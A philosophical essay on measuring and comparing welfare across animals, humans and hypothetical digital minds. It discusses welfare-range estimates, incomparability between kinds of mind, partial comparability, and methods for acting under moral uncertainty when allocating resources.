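*Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024), a book-length report on the project, estimates the welfare range of shrimp at 8 per cent of the human range, compared with 3.1 per cent in the table. The choice of method affects the estimate far more than this revision does. A shrimp has roughly a millionth as many neurons as a human, so an estimate based on neuron counts alone would be about 80,000 times lower than the book's. But a neuron count leaves out where the neurons are and how they connect, and it is unclear how the total relates to the intensity of feelings.

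### Hens and healthy years

To compare benefits to different species, we multiply an animal's range by the change in its position within that range and by how long the change lasts. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with hens moved from conventional cages to a cage-free system. Suppose a hen's range is 0.1, caged hens are on average halfway from neutral to their worst possible state, and cage-free hens are a quarter of the way. Over one year, each hen then gains the equivalent of 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025 years of healthy human life.

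With the published median of 0.332 for chickens, the gain is 0.083 per hen per year, so moving twelve hens for a year does about as much good as one healthy year for a person. Matching that year takes 2,000 hens at the 5th percentile and about five at the 95th.

The calculation also assumes that the worst state is as far below neutral as the best is above it. Suppose humans range from −50 to 50 and chickens from −9 to 1. The chickens' range is still a tenth as wide as ours, but a quarter of its negative part is now 2.25 units. Since a healthy human year is worth 50, each hen gains 0.045, nearly twice as much as before. Rethink Priorities gives a similar example in which humans range from 0 to 100, and puts the gain at 0.225. That seems to be an error, because 2.25 divided by 100 is 0.0225.

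With a shared zero as well as a shared unit, we can also ask who is better off. If we treat the earlier scores for the sheepdog and the woman as positions in the positive half of each one's range, then, as with π, the dog is better off at that moment only if its range is more than 0.6 of hers. The project didn't study dogs, but its estimate for pigs has a median somewhat below 0.6 and a 95th percentile well above it. So even someone who accepts the whole method can't be very confident about which is better off.

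Welfare ranges describe a moment, so to compare whole lives we must also count how long they last. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for ten years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a human who lives for eighty. The ranges therefore don't imply that three chickens are worth one person.

### Two otters and some crayfish

Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, explains why better data alone can't justify comparing one animal's welfare with another's. Browning used to work with two otters, Paddy and Sneezy. Suppose each gets some crayfish, and we combine their calls and changes in heart rate into a single score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. We can't tell from these scores whether Paddy enjoys the crayfish more, or the two enjoy it equally and Sneezy shows it less.

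To choose between them, we have to assume that the otters are alike in some way. Across all conditions, Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. If we assume that their best and worst feelings are equally intense, each otter is a little over halfway up its own scale, so they enjoy the crayfish about equally. If we assume instead that a given score reflects the same intensity of feeling in both, Paddy enjoys the crayfish twice as much as Sneezy does.

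Welfare scientists who compare species usually assume equal capacity, as Bracke did when comparing cows and hens. Browning notes that estimates based on brain size or cognitive complexity rely on a different assumption, that the proxy has the same relationship to the capacity for feeling in every species. The Moral Weight Project relies on a version of this assumption for each of its traits. If flexible learning is associated with intense feelings in pigs but not in octopuses, the octopus's score is misleading, and the simulation will not show the error.

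These assumptions can't be tested directly, but there can be evidence for them. The brain structures that produce feelings seem to have a common origin, at least across mammals. Animals that evolved to meet similar challenges may also have similar feelings. If several independent indicators agree, an animal's feelings are a more likely explanation than a quirk of one indicator. This evidence is fairly strong when comparing two otters. Browning thinks it is probably too weak for comparing a lion and a lungfish, and that a zoo choosing between a heated rock for the lion and new logs for ten lungfish may have to use an ethical rule that doesn't require comparing their welfare.

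The choice of traits can also introduce bias. For example, picking up another animal's emotions may be good evidence of feeling in a social species, but its absence means little in an octopus, which lives mostly alone. The project also recorded most traits only as present or absent, so parental care counts the same in a hen as in a human. Rethink Priorities accepts this last criticism but says that any way of grading parental care would probably favour humans. It defends its long list of traits by saying that each has some theoretical support and that no independent check could show which to drop. But the lack of a check is the problem Browning describes, and a longer list doesn't solve it.

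### Results that seem too kind to animals

Many people can't believe that a chicken's welfare range is a third of a human's. In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer asks how we should react if the method instead found that chickens and humans have the same range. Some people would object that we'd then have to spend vastly more on chickens. Fischer replies that a welfare range implies no spending policy without a moral theory such as utilitarianism, and that the theory may be what is wrong.

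Other people find it obvious that chickens feel less than humans do. Fischer doesn't trust this intuition, because nobody has been able to check such judgments against the facts, as weather forecasters check theirs. People may also confuse variety with intensity. Humans probably have kinds of grief that chickens lack, but grief needn't be more intense at its peak than the pain of a broken limb. In one experiment, participants read a description of a marsupial, and those who were also told that people hunt it for food judged it less capable of suffering than the others did.

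Greater intelligence might not widen the welfare range. On what Fischer calls the *expansion hypothesis*, a more sophisticated mind has more intense extremes of feeling. On the *compression hypothesis*, the extremes stay the same and the mind makes finer distinctions between them, so one animal might feel 99 grades of pain below the worst and another only three. Chickens might even need stronger pains than we do, because they can't reason about how to avoid future injuries.

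This is a good answer to people who would dismiss the results out of hand, and Fischer claims only that equality wouldn't be surprising if hedonism is true. But it also counts against intuitions that favour animals. One argument that neuron counts understate a dog's capacity was that using them would imply that a barely miserable person is worse off than a dog in agony. Nobody has checked that intuition against the facts either. If we set all such judgments aside, we have very little reason to prefer a median of 0.332 for chickens to one of 0.03.

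### What a perfectionist can accept

If hedonism is true, the argument for incomparability fails, because pleasure is a standard that applies to every kind. This doesn't depend on data about pigs or salmon, and such data can't persuade anyone who rejects hedonism. The project is useful mainly to people who already believe there is a common quantity and want to know how much of it each animal can have.

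Fischer suggests that perfectionists should expect equal ranges, because any theory that judges flourishing by species-specific standards seems to imply them. That doesn't follow. Such a theory may give a perfect score to both a flourishing chicken and a flourishing human, but Višak and a defender of incomparability disagree about whether two perfect scores amount to equal well-being.

Rethink Priorities also argues that rejecting hedonism should reduce its estimates for animals by about two-thirds at most, since pleasure and pain matter a great deal on nearly every theory. The median for chickens could then fall from 0.332 to as low as about 0.11. Suppose that humans have goods that chickens entirely lack, such as knowledge and achievement, and that these widen the human range without affecting the chicken's. The estimate would fall by two-thirds if these goods added twice as much to the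 human range as pleasure and pain do, and by 99 per cent if they added 99 times as much.

The two-thirds limit may be reasonable for someone like Kagan, who puts pleasure and knowledge on a single list. Kraut would find it harder to accept, because he ranks the goods of the best human lives above any amount of an oyster's pleasure. If a similar gap separated those goods from a chicken's pleasures, no finite multiple would be large enough. A perfectionist who thinks humans and chickens have no common standard will deny that there is a total to reduce.

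Perfectionists could try to apply the method to their own theory. The journal article allows for this, and suggests choosing proxies for what welfare consists in under that theory and having a panel of experts weight them. But Browning doubts that the non-hedonic accounts used in animal welfare science would make comparison easier. If welfare is health, it is hard to say whether a lion with a kidney infection is better or worse off than a lungfish with an injured fin. If welfare is natural behaviour, we can imagine scoring every animal for naturalness, but a gazelle being eaten by a predator would score well, and nearly all humans would score badly.

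A panel could still agree on weights, and the simulation would produce a median and an interval. The interval would reflect how much the experts and studies differed, but not whether there was a fact for them to be right or wrong about, because the simulation would produce an interval either way.

A more promising approach is to accept welfare ranges as a measure of one part of well-being. On Kauppinen's account, how bad a pain is doesn't depend on the sufferer's species. A perfectionist who accepts this can use the estimates to compare how much different animals suffer, while denying that they measure how a sheepdog's herding compares with a woman's reading. This would cover most decisions about cages and slaughter, where suffering is the main concern. It would help less with the three lives at the start of the discussion, since much of what is good in the woman's life is not pleasure, and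 the theorem-prover may feel very little.

### Minds without a shared biology

Nearly all the evidence for Browning's similarity assumptions comes from biology. Mammals have common brain structures, and a wider group of animals has a shared evolutionary history, but a digital mind shares neither with them. Even if fast information processing goes with intense feelings in animals, it might go with mild feelings in a computer, or with none.

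A detailed simulation of a human brain would be the easiest digital mind to compare with us, because it would at least preserve the brain's organisation. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, who thought brain simulations were the type of computer system most likely to be capable of subjective experience in principle. But the experts expected the first digital minds to be machine learning systems, whose inner workings may have much less in common with ours.

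Schukraft's definition of capacity also becomes hard to apply to digital minds. It excluded the pig engineered for intense pleasure because such a pig is far outside the normal variation for its species, but a digital mind may have no normal variation. If its developer could double the intensity of its feelings by changing a setting, it is unclear whether its capacity includes the higher level. Counting only the present settings would mean that every update could change the mind's capacity. McMahan had a similar difficulty in deciding what counts as native potential.

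The choice between the compression and expansion hypotheses matters far more for digital minds than for animals. Fischer notes that humans may be able to hold as few as four items in working memory. Suppose a chicken can hold three and a digital mind can hold 4,000, and that working memory is our only proxy for welfare range.

| How the range depends on working memory | Chicken | Human | Digital mind |
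|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (compression) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With its square root | 0.87 | 1 | 32 |
| In direct proportion (expansion) | 0.75 | 1 | 1,000 |

The three rules give similar answers for the chicken but differ by a factor of a thousand for the digital mind. We can't use studies of animals to choose between them, because no animal has a memory nearly that large. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents raised the same doubt about super-beneficiaries, suggesting that greater computing power might let a mind draw finer distinctions between its states without giving it proportionally more capacity for well-being.

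There is still some hope for comparing the well-being of animals and digital minds. Many decisions require only a rough comparison, and it may be enough to know that one mind is suffering and another isn't. Unlike chickens, digital minds might also be able to describe their experiences. Such reports are weak evidence at present, because a system trained on human writing can produce a convincing description of pain whether or not it feels any, but researchers may learn to test them against what happens inside the system. Researchers have also made some progress in comparing the well-being of two humans, and of two species, though people once doubted that either could be done. That progress depended on shared biology, which digital minds lack, so it is a weaker reason for hope in their case.

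### Forecasts without a unit

In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin think digital minds might have deeper or more intense feelings than any existing animal, because engineers could build kinds of mind that natural selection never produced. They also mention the speed of digital minds, as Shulman and Bostrom did.

How much welfare a mind can gain or lose in a calendar year depends on its speed as well as its welfare range. A mind with a range of only 0.1 that runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain could gain or lose up to 100 times as much welfare in a year as a human, although its experiences would be at most a tenth as intense as ours can be. This assumes that an experience counts for as long as it seems to last. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents pointed out that speed makes no difference if clock time matters instead.

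Mogensen and colleagues see another obstacle: we lack good indicators of pleasure and pain in machines. Researchers can draw on many scientific theories of consciousness to derive signs of it in an AI system, but they have few comparable theories of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. Much of what neuroscientists know about this concerns particular parts of animal brains. A digital mind might also be conscious without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant, in which case hedonism implies that its welfare range is zero, however intelligent it is.

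Caviola and Saad asked respondents to forecast the total welfare capacity of digital minds, assuming that a machine-learning system becomes the first digital mind by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds would match the combined capacity of 1,000 humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. A few respondents expected far slower growth, so the mean time to match a billion humans was about 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

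The rapid growth in these forecasts comes mainly from the number of minds. Software is easy to copy, and the computing power used to train one mind could run a great many. One line of reasoning in the responses starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A trillion digital minds that each needed as much would require 10²⁷ operations per second, which may be available by the time the first digital mind exists. To turn this number of minds into an amount of welfare, we have to assume that a mind using as much computation as a brain has about as much capacity for welfare.

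Survey respondents had to make a similar comparison, because they were to count only minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. Some objected that we lack a clear idea of the limits of human happiness and suffering, and therefore of the unit they were using in their forecasts. One alternative was to use the average intensity of a being's ordinary experiences, but we would still have to decide which circumstances count as ordinary.

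Respondents also disagreed about what proportion of digital minds humans would create intentionally. One large group answered almost none and another answered most or all, with a median of 37 per cent. Intention matters for welfare because a company that sets out to make a digital mind might design it to be happy, whereas one that creates a mind by accident will probably not have considered its happiness. Respondents leaned slightly towards expecting positive welfare, but a fifth expected it to be negative overall. A wide welfare range would make either outcome more important, since it allows for worse suffering as well as greater happiness.

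*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, published in January 2026, estimates the probability that a system is conscious under several theories. From a starting probability of one in six, the estimates for chickens moved to between 0.2 and 0.82, depending on the theory. Chickens scored higher than large language models under every theory except the two that emphasise complex thinking and resemblance to a person. These estimates correspond to part of the Moral Weight Project's final adjustment, for the probability that a being feels anything. They don't measure how intense a language model's feelings would be if it had any.

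*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) forecasts that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by the early 2030s, and billions by 2050. It counts any AI system with enough outward signs of a mind as a "digital mind", whether or not the system is conscious. It also proposes a measure of "mindedness". A system scores from 1 to 3 on each of five traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, and its mindedness is the total squared, divided by 225. A total of 10 therefore gives about twice the mindedness of a total of 7.

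This gives different AI systems a common scale, but it measures how much a system *seems* like a someone, and Shiller doesn't offer it as a scale of welfare. A system could get the highest score and feel nothing. Shiller explains that forecasting welfare would require predicting what future systems will be like inside, and that theories of welfare may disagree even about systems we understand completely. For example, if a system had strong desires but few conscious experiences, its welfare range could be large on a desire theory and close to zero on the hedonism that the Moral Weight Project assumes.

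## What incomparability would mean for claims about super-beneficiaries

If the argument for incomparability succeeds, minds of different kinds have no common unit of well-being. A forecast that digital minds will match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans would then be neither too high nor too low. The argument would also undermine most ways of contradicting the forecast.

### Claims and denials

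The case for super-beneficiaries includes several claims that depend on different comparisons of well-being. The table covers four of them under the strictest version of the argument, in which different kinds of mind share neither a unit of well-being nor a zero point.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Denials that fail with it | What remains true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digital mind is better off than any human | Levels | It is at most as well off as the best-off human; it is exactly as well off | It is not better off |
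| It gains more from the same resources | Differences | It gains less; it gains exactly as much | It does not gain more |
| Digital minds have more well-being in total | Totals | Humans have more; the totals are equal | Digital minds do not have more |
| Digital minds have stronger claims to resources | Differences if claims rest on gains, levels if they rest on being worse off, neither if they rest on rights | Human claims are at least as strong, if claims rest on gains or levels | Claims that rest on rights can still differ in strength |

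The claim about totals requires the most comparability. It needs a shared zero as well as a shared unit, because moving the zero for digital minds by one point changes the total for a billion of them by a billion points.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that digital minds will eventually be able to produce "vastly greater welfare per unit of resources" than humans. On the strict argument, neither this claim nor their more modest suggestion that digital minds could at least equal humans in flourishing is true. Višak's Equality View also fails on this argument, as does the idea that a digital mind is at most as well off as a flourishing human because it can do no better than flourish fully as the kind of thing it is.

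If a human and a digital mind are incomparable in well-being, it is true that the digital mind is not better off, but it doesn't follow that it is worse off or equally well off. That inference works only where one of the three relations always holds, as it does for weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the number four and the colour blue, which can't be compared for tastiness. Four is not tastier than blue, but it isn't less tasty or equally tasty either. Tastiness doesn't apply to numbers or colours, whereas well-being applies to both humans and digital minds, but the inference fails in the same way.

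The claim that digital minds would not be better off than us is therefore less comforting than it sounds, because we would not be better off than them either. If a government had to choose which kind should populate a new settlement, the argument would give it no reason based on well-being to choose humans.

### What survives

Incomparability across kinds would not affect comparisons within a kind. If two theorem-proving minds have the same nature, one can be far better off than the other, and an engineer can ask which design produces more well-being per kilowatt-hour. Many routes to super-beneficiaries would still lead to digital minds that are much better off than earlier ones of the same kind.

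Some digital minds might be of our kind. A detailed simulation of a human brain could think, love and worry much as the original person did. If that is enough for the human standard to apply to it, we can compare its life with ours. A simulation that lived 120 times as many equally good years on the same energy would then be a super-beneficiary, even if the argument for incomparability is sound, because that argument would apply only to minds unlike ours.

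Comparisons of well-being could also still guide choices that affect only one kind of mind, such as which patients should get a scarce drug or which copies of a mind a data centre should pause. But the most important decisions about energy, land and public money will probably affect several kinds at once.

For those decisions, some claims to resources don't depend on comparing well-being. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had equal political rights and outnumbered us, democratic principles would entitle them to control taxes and the system of property. Applying those principles requires only counting voters. A universal basic income raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a state has 2,000 units of money to share among 100 humans, who each need 10 units to survive, and 9,900 digital minds, who each need 0.1. An equal payment gives everyone 0.2 units, which is twice what each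 digital mind needs but too little to keep the humans alive.

But fairness may not require equal payments. Arb Research, commenting on Shulman and Bostrom's paper, notes that many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. States could likewise pay humans more because they need more. In the example, paying each being what it needs costs 1,000 for the humans and 990 for the digital minds, which the state can just afford. We can work out what each being needs by its own standard, without asking whether a human who barely gets by is as well off as a digital mind that barely gets by.

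Need is no longer a sufficient guide if the digital minds copy themselves. Doubling their number raises the cost to 2,980, and the state has to turn someone away. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair. They argue that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably restrict that too, perhaps by issuing permits or making parents pay a deposit towards each child's needs.

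Claims based on how far a being falls short of its own standard can also hold even if well-being can't be compared across kinds, and they won't always favour humans. Companies might routinely delete digital minds to make room for newer versions. A mind that could have run for a century but is deleted after a week has had about 0.02 per cent of its possible life, whereas a person who could have lived to 80 but dies at 40 has had half. Someone who cares about equal fortune could conclude that the mind has the stronger claim to more time, without saying that it was worse off than the person.

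### Sharing resources when the exchange rate is uncertain

So far we have assumed that nothing limits how much a unit of digital flourishing might be worth in human terms. A less extreme view limits the exchange rate to a range. The economist Amartya Sen developed this idea for comparisons between people. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), he observes that economists had concentrated on two extremes, full comparability and none, although many everyday judgments fit neither.

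In the Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) gives the example of Nero and the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans combined lost, even if we can't put everyone's well-being on one exact scale. Sen calls this *partial comparability*, and says that a rather limited amount of it is often enough to make a decision.

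Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes a rule that multiplies each person's well-being by a weight but allows a range of sets of weights instead of just one. One outcome is better than another if its weighted total is higher for every set of weights in the range. This ranks more pairs of outcomes than a rule that approves a change only if nobody loses, but it still leaves some pairs unranked.

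Suppose, for example, that one unit of digital flourishing could be worth anything from 0.1 to 100 units of human flourishing. Shulman and Bostrom discuss three ways of dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries who already exist: everything to humans (A), everything to the digital minds (B), or 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans (C). They suggest that C could be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as A, because an economy run by digital minds would be much richer than ours.

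Suppose humans gain 100 units under A and 90 under C, and the digital minds gain 500 of their own units under B and 499.95 under C. These are gains over receiving nothing, so we don't need a shared zero. The total gain is *H* + *rD*, where *H* is the human gain, *D* is the digital gain and *r* is the exchange rate.

| Policy | Human gain | Digital gain | Total if *r* = 0.1 | Total if *r* = 1 | Total if *r* = 100 |
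|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to humans | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B: all to digital minds | 0 | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50,000 |
| C: 0.01 per cent to humans | 90 | 499.95 | 139.995 | 589.95 | 50,085 |

C has the highest total at both ends of the range. Each total changes linearly with *r*, so C also has the highest total everywhere in between and is therefore better than both A and B. A and B are unranked, because A has the higher total when *r* is below 0.2 and B does when *r* is above 0.2. If we want the greatest total gain, we can choose C without ranking A and B.

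This result requires some limits on the exchange rate, though they can be quite loose. C ranks below A if *r* is below about 0.02, and below B if *r* is above 1,800. The strict argument for incomparability allows every positive rate, which leaves all three policies unranked. Anyone who wants to exclude the extreme rates has to accept that something connects the standards for the two kinds, which contradicts the argument's second premise.

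The ranking also depends heavily on the estimate of 90 per cent. The commentary criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not explaining it, and suggests that they may be relying on the fact that extra wealth does less for people who already have plenty. If humans gained only 1 unit under C, none of the three policies could be ranked against the others, even within the range from 0.1 to 100. C must give humans slightly more than half of what they would get under A to rank above A, and more than 5 units to rank above B.

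### Choosing between unranked options

If C were not available, we would have to choose between A and B. One theory of choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *optimization*, requires an option that is at least as good as every alternative, and neither A nor B is. Sen's rule of *maximization* allows any option that is not worse than another available one, so we could choose either A or B. If C is available, we must choose C under this rule.

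A series of choices that this rule allows can leave some worse off and no one better off. Suppose a government switches from A to B, as the rule permits. It may then switch to a wasteful version of A, in which humans gain 95 units instead of 100, because 95 lies between 50 and 50,000 and so this version is unranked against B. Humans are now 5 units worse off than under A, and no one has gained. If someone offers to restore the original policy for a small fee, the government has reason to pay.

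John Broome replies that ending up in a worse position isn't irrational if you have changed your mind and no longer stand by your earlier choice, but endorsing both choices at once is. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can commit to one and so create a new reason to stick with it. This would prevent the waste, but a strict defender of incomparability can't use it without accepting that the options are comparable. A simpler protection is never to accept an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. But then what a government may do today depends on what it refused years ago.

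A more serious problem arises if different kinds are completely incomparable. The rule would then let us cure one person's headache instead of sparing a million digital minds from agony. It would also let digital minds abandon humanity to give one of their own a slightly better afternoon. Whoever had the power to decide could always favour their own kind without ever choosing a worse option. The rule would allow this, though other moral principles might forbid it.

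Risk adds a further complication, which Caspar Hare illustrates with a puzzle about options that are on a par. Imagine that a coin toss will decide who benefits:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Humans gain 101 | Digital minds gain 501 |
| Plan Y | Digital minds gain 500 | Humans gain 100 |

Plan X offers the same chances as Plan Y with a little extra for whoever wins, so it seems clearly better. Yet however the coin lands, X's result is unranked against Y's. Hare thinks we should still choose X. Applied to expected totals, Sen's method also favors X, because at any exchange rate *r*, X's average, (101 + 501*r*)/2, is higher than Y's, (100 + 500*r*)/2.

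### Uncertainty between theories

Few people are certain that well-being is relative to kind. Suppose someone has 30 per cent credence, or degree of belief, in a kind-relative account on which humans and digital minds are incomparable, and 70 per cent in hedonism. One common method for acting under moral uncertainty is to score each option on each theory, multiply each score by the credence in that theory, and add the results for each option.

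In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, MacAskill (2013) argues that incomparability is "infectious" and poses a serious problem for this method. If the kind-relative account gives no score to A relative to B, even 1 per cent credence in that account would leave the expected value undefined, however confident we are in hedonism. MacAskill presents this as a problem to solve, not as a reason to stop ranking our options.

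In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord distinguish *mild* incomparability, where we can sometimes trade off one value against another, from *radical* incomparability, where we never can. They consider a method that fills in a theory's missing comparisons in every way consistent with that theory. Each way is a "completion", and one option is better than another if it has the higher expected score on every completion.

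The range from 0.1 to 100 is a case of mild incomparability. Suppose that a human unit has the same value on both theories, and that hedonism values a digital unit at one human unit. Policy B is then 400 units ahead of A on hedonism. The completion least favourable to B uses a rate of 0.1, which puts A ahead by 50. With weights of 0.7 on hedonism and 0.3 on the kind-relative account, B's lead counts for 280 and A's for 15. Including hedonism therefore makes B better on every completion, whereas the kind-relative account alone left A and B unranked.

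With radical incomparability, a completion can use any numbers. One completion makes a unit of human flourishing worth a million times as much as hedonism implies, so A leads by about 100 million. Thirty per cent of that is far more than 280, so B is no longer better on every completion. In an extreme case from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, someone is 99.99 per cent certain of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01 per cent to the view that no two people's well-being can be compared. On this method, that person can't conclude that saving a hundred lives is better than preventing a different person's headache.

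They question the assumption that the completions are on the same scale as utilitarianism, since the kind-relative account itself contains so few comparisons. They therefore rescale each theory's scores to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, so that no completion can swamp utilitarianism just by having enormous numbers.

We can apply this to policies A and B and a third option, giving the resources to nobody. The table gives each lead in standard deviations (the square root of the variance). It also includes a case in which B is only slightly better than A under hedonism.

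| Gain from B on hedonism (A is 100) | B's lead on hedonism | A's greatest lead on the kind-relative account | Leads multiplied by credence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.85 | 2.12 | 1.30 for B, 0.64 for A | B is better |
| 110 | 0.20 | 2.12 | 0.14 for B, 0.64 for A | Unranked |

At 30 per cent credence, the incomparability doesn't affect every choice. Hedonism determines the choice when the policies differ greatly by its measure. When they differ only slightly, it doesn't, because some completions of the kind-relative account favour A strongly enough to outweigh hedonism, while others favour B.

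Christian Tarsney objects that the two theories may not be entirely incomparable. Suppose one person values only pleasure, and another values pleasure and beauty but thinks the two can't be weighed against each other. They seem to agree about the value of pleasure. A hedonist would likewise seem to agree about agony with a perfectionist who accepts that it is equally bad in every kind of mind, so it is odd to rescale their theories as if they had nothing in common.

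MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively suggest that we could also equalise the variance of the incomparable values *within* a theory. Applied to different kinds of mind, this would give human and digital flourishing equal weight in our decisions. However, Shulman and Bostrom criticise a similar way of comparing preferences because it could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. They also note that giving everyone equal weight mostly rules out super-beneficiaries whose advantage comes from very strong preferences. The method would help us decide, but using it would mean assuming much of what is in dispute.

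A quicker argument could also lead us to follow hedonism. Jacob Ross argues that we may ignore nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else, when deciding what to do, because if it is true, we lose nothing by acting as if it were false. We could try to ignore kind-relative accounts in the same way whenever they fail to rank two options, so that even a little credence in hedonism would settle the choice.

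MacAskill replies that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible ones and leads to circular preferences. For example, one theory might rank A above B, a second B above C, and a third C above A, with none ranking any other pair. If we ignore each theory whenever it doesn't rank a pair, we should prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ignoring a kind-relative account is also harder to justify than ignoring nihilism, because it means ignoring reasons to help. On nihilism there is no reason to help anyone, but on a kind-relative account there is a reason to help the humans and a reason to help the digital minds, and no way to weigh one against the other.

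### Replies to the utility monster that need no common scale

Nozick's utility monster is a problem for views on which we should give resources to whoever gains the most from them. Many people reject such views, whether or not well-being is comparable. Shulman and Bostrom mention theories on which giving away everything you own is admirable but not a duty, and on which taking other people's property to produce a greater benefit is wrong. But such theories may demand more than they seem to, according to the commentary, since at least one philosopher has argued that contractualism, usually thought less demanding than utilitarianism, requires just as much giving.

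Someone might instead argue that we owe more to members of our own communities. That argument doesn't require comparing well-being either, but it doesn't reliably favour humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we may have closer ties to digital assistants and colleagues than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

If the digital minds don't exist yet, we could try to avoid the problem by not creating them. On a *person-affecting* view, morality is about making people happy, not creating additional happy people. Creating super-beneficiaries would then be wrong if it harmed the humans who already exist, and we can measure that harm entirely by human standards. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. According to the commentary, however, we can regard the creation of happy people as neutral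 without accepting the strict version, on which an action is good only if it makes some particular person better off. Once super-beneficiaries exist, though, their happiness counts too.

A welfarist, who thinks only well-being matters, could also give less weight to each further gain as a group's total rises. This is similar to giving priority to the worse off, but applies to groups instead of individuals. Whether it avoids the need for a common scale depends on the weighting. Suppose each group's gain is proportional to its share of the resources, and the whole budget would produce either 100 human units or 500 digital ones. If we maximize the sum of the square roots of the two groups' gains, the human share is 1/(1 + 5*r*), where *r* is the number of human units one digital unit is worth. That share is 67 per cent when *r* is 0.1 but 0.2 per cent when *r* is 100, so we still need to know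 the exchange rate.

If we add the logarithms of the gains instead, the best division is half each, whatever the exchange rate. Multiplying all the digital gains by 100 adds the same amount to the score of every division, so it can't change which division is best. Humans would still get half if the digital minds were a thousand times as efficient as humans, or if there were no fact about how efficient they are.

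The difficulty is deciding what counts as a group. If each kind of mind is one group, each group's share doesn't depend on its size, so a hundred humans would get as much as a billion digital minds. If companies then released 98 more kinds of mind, the human share would fall from a half to a hundredth.
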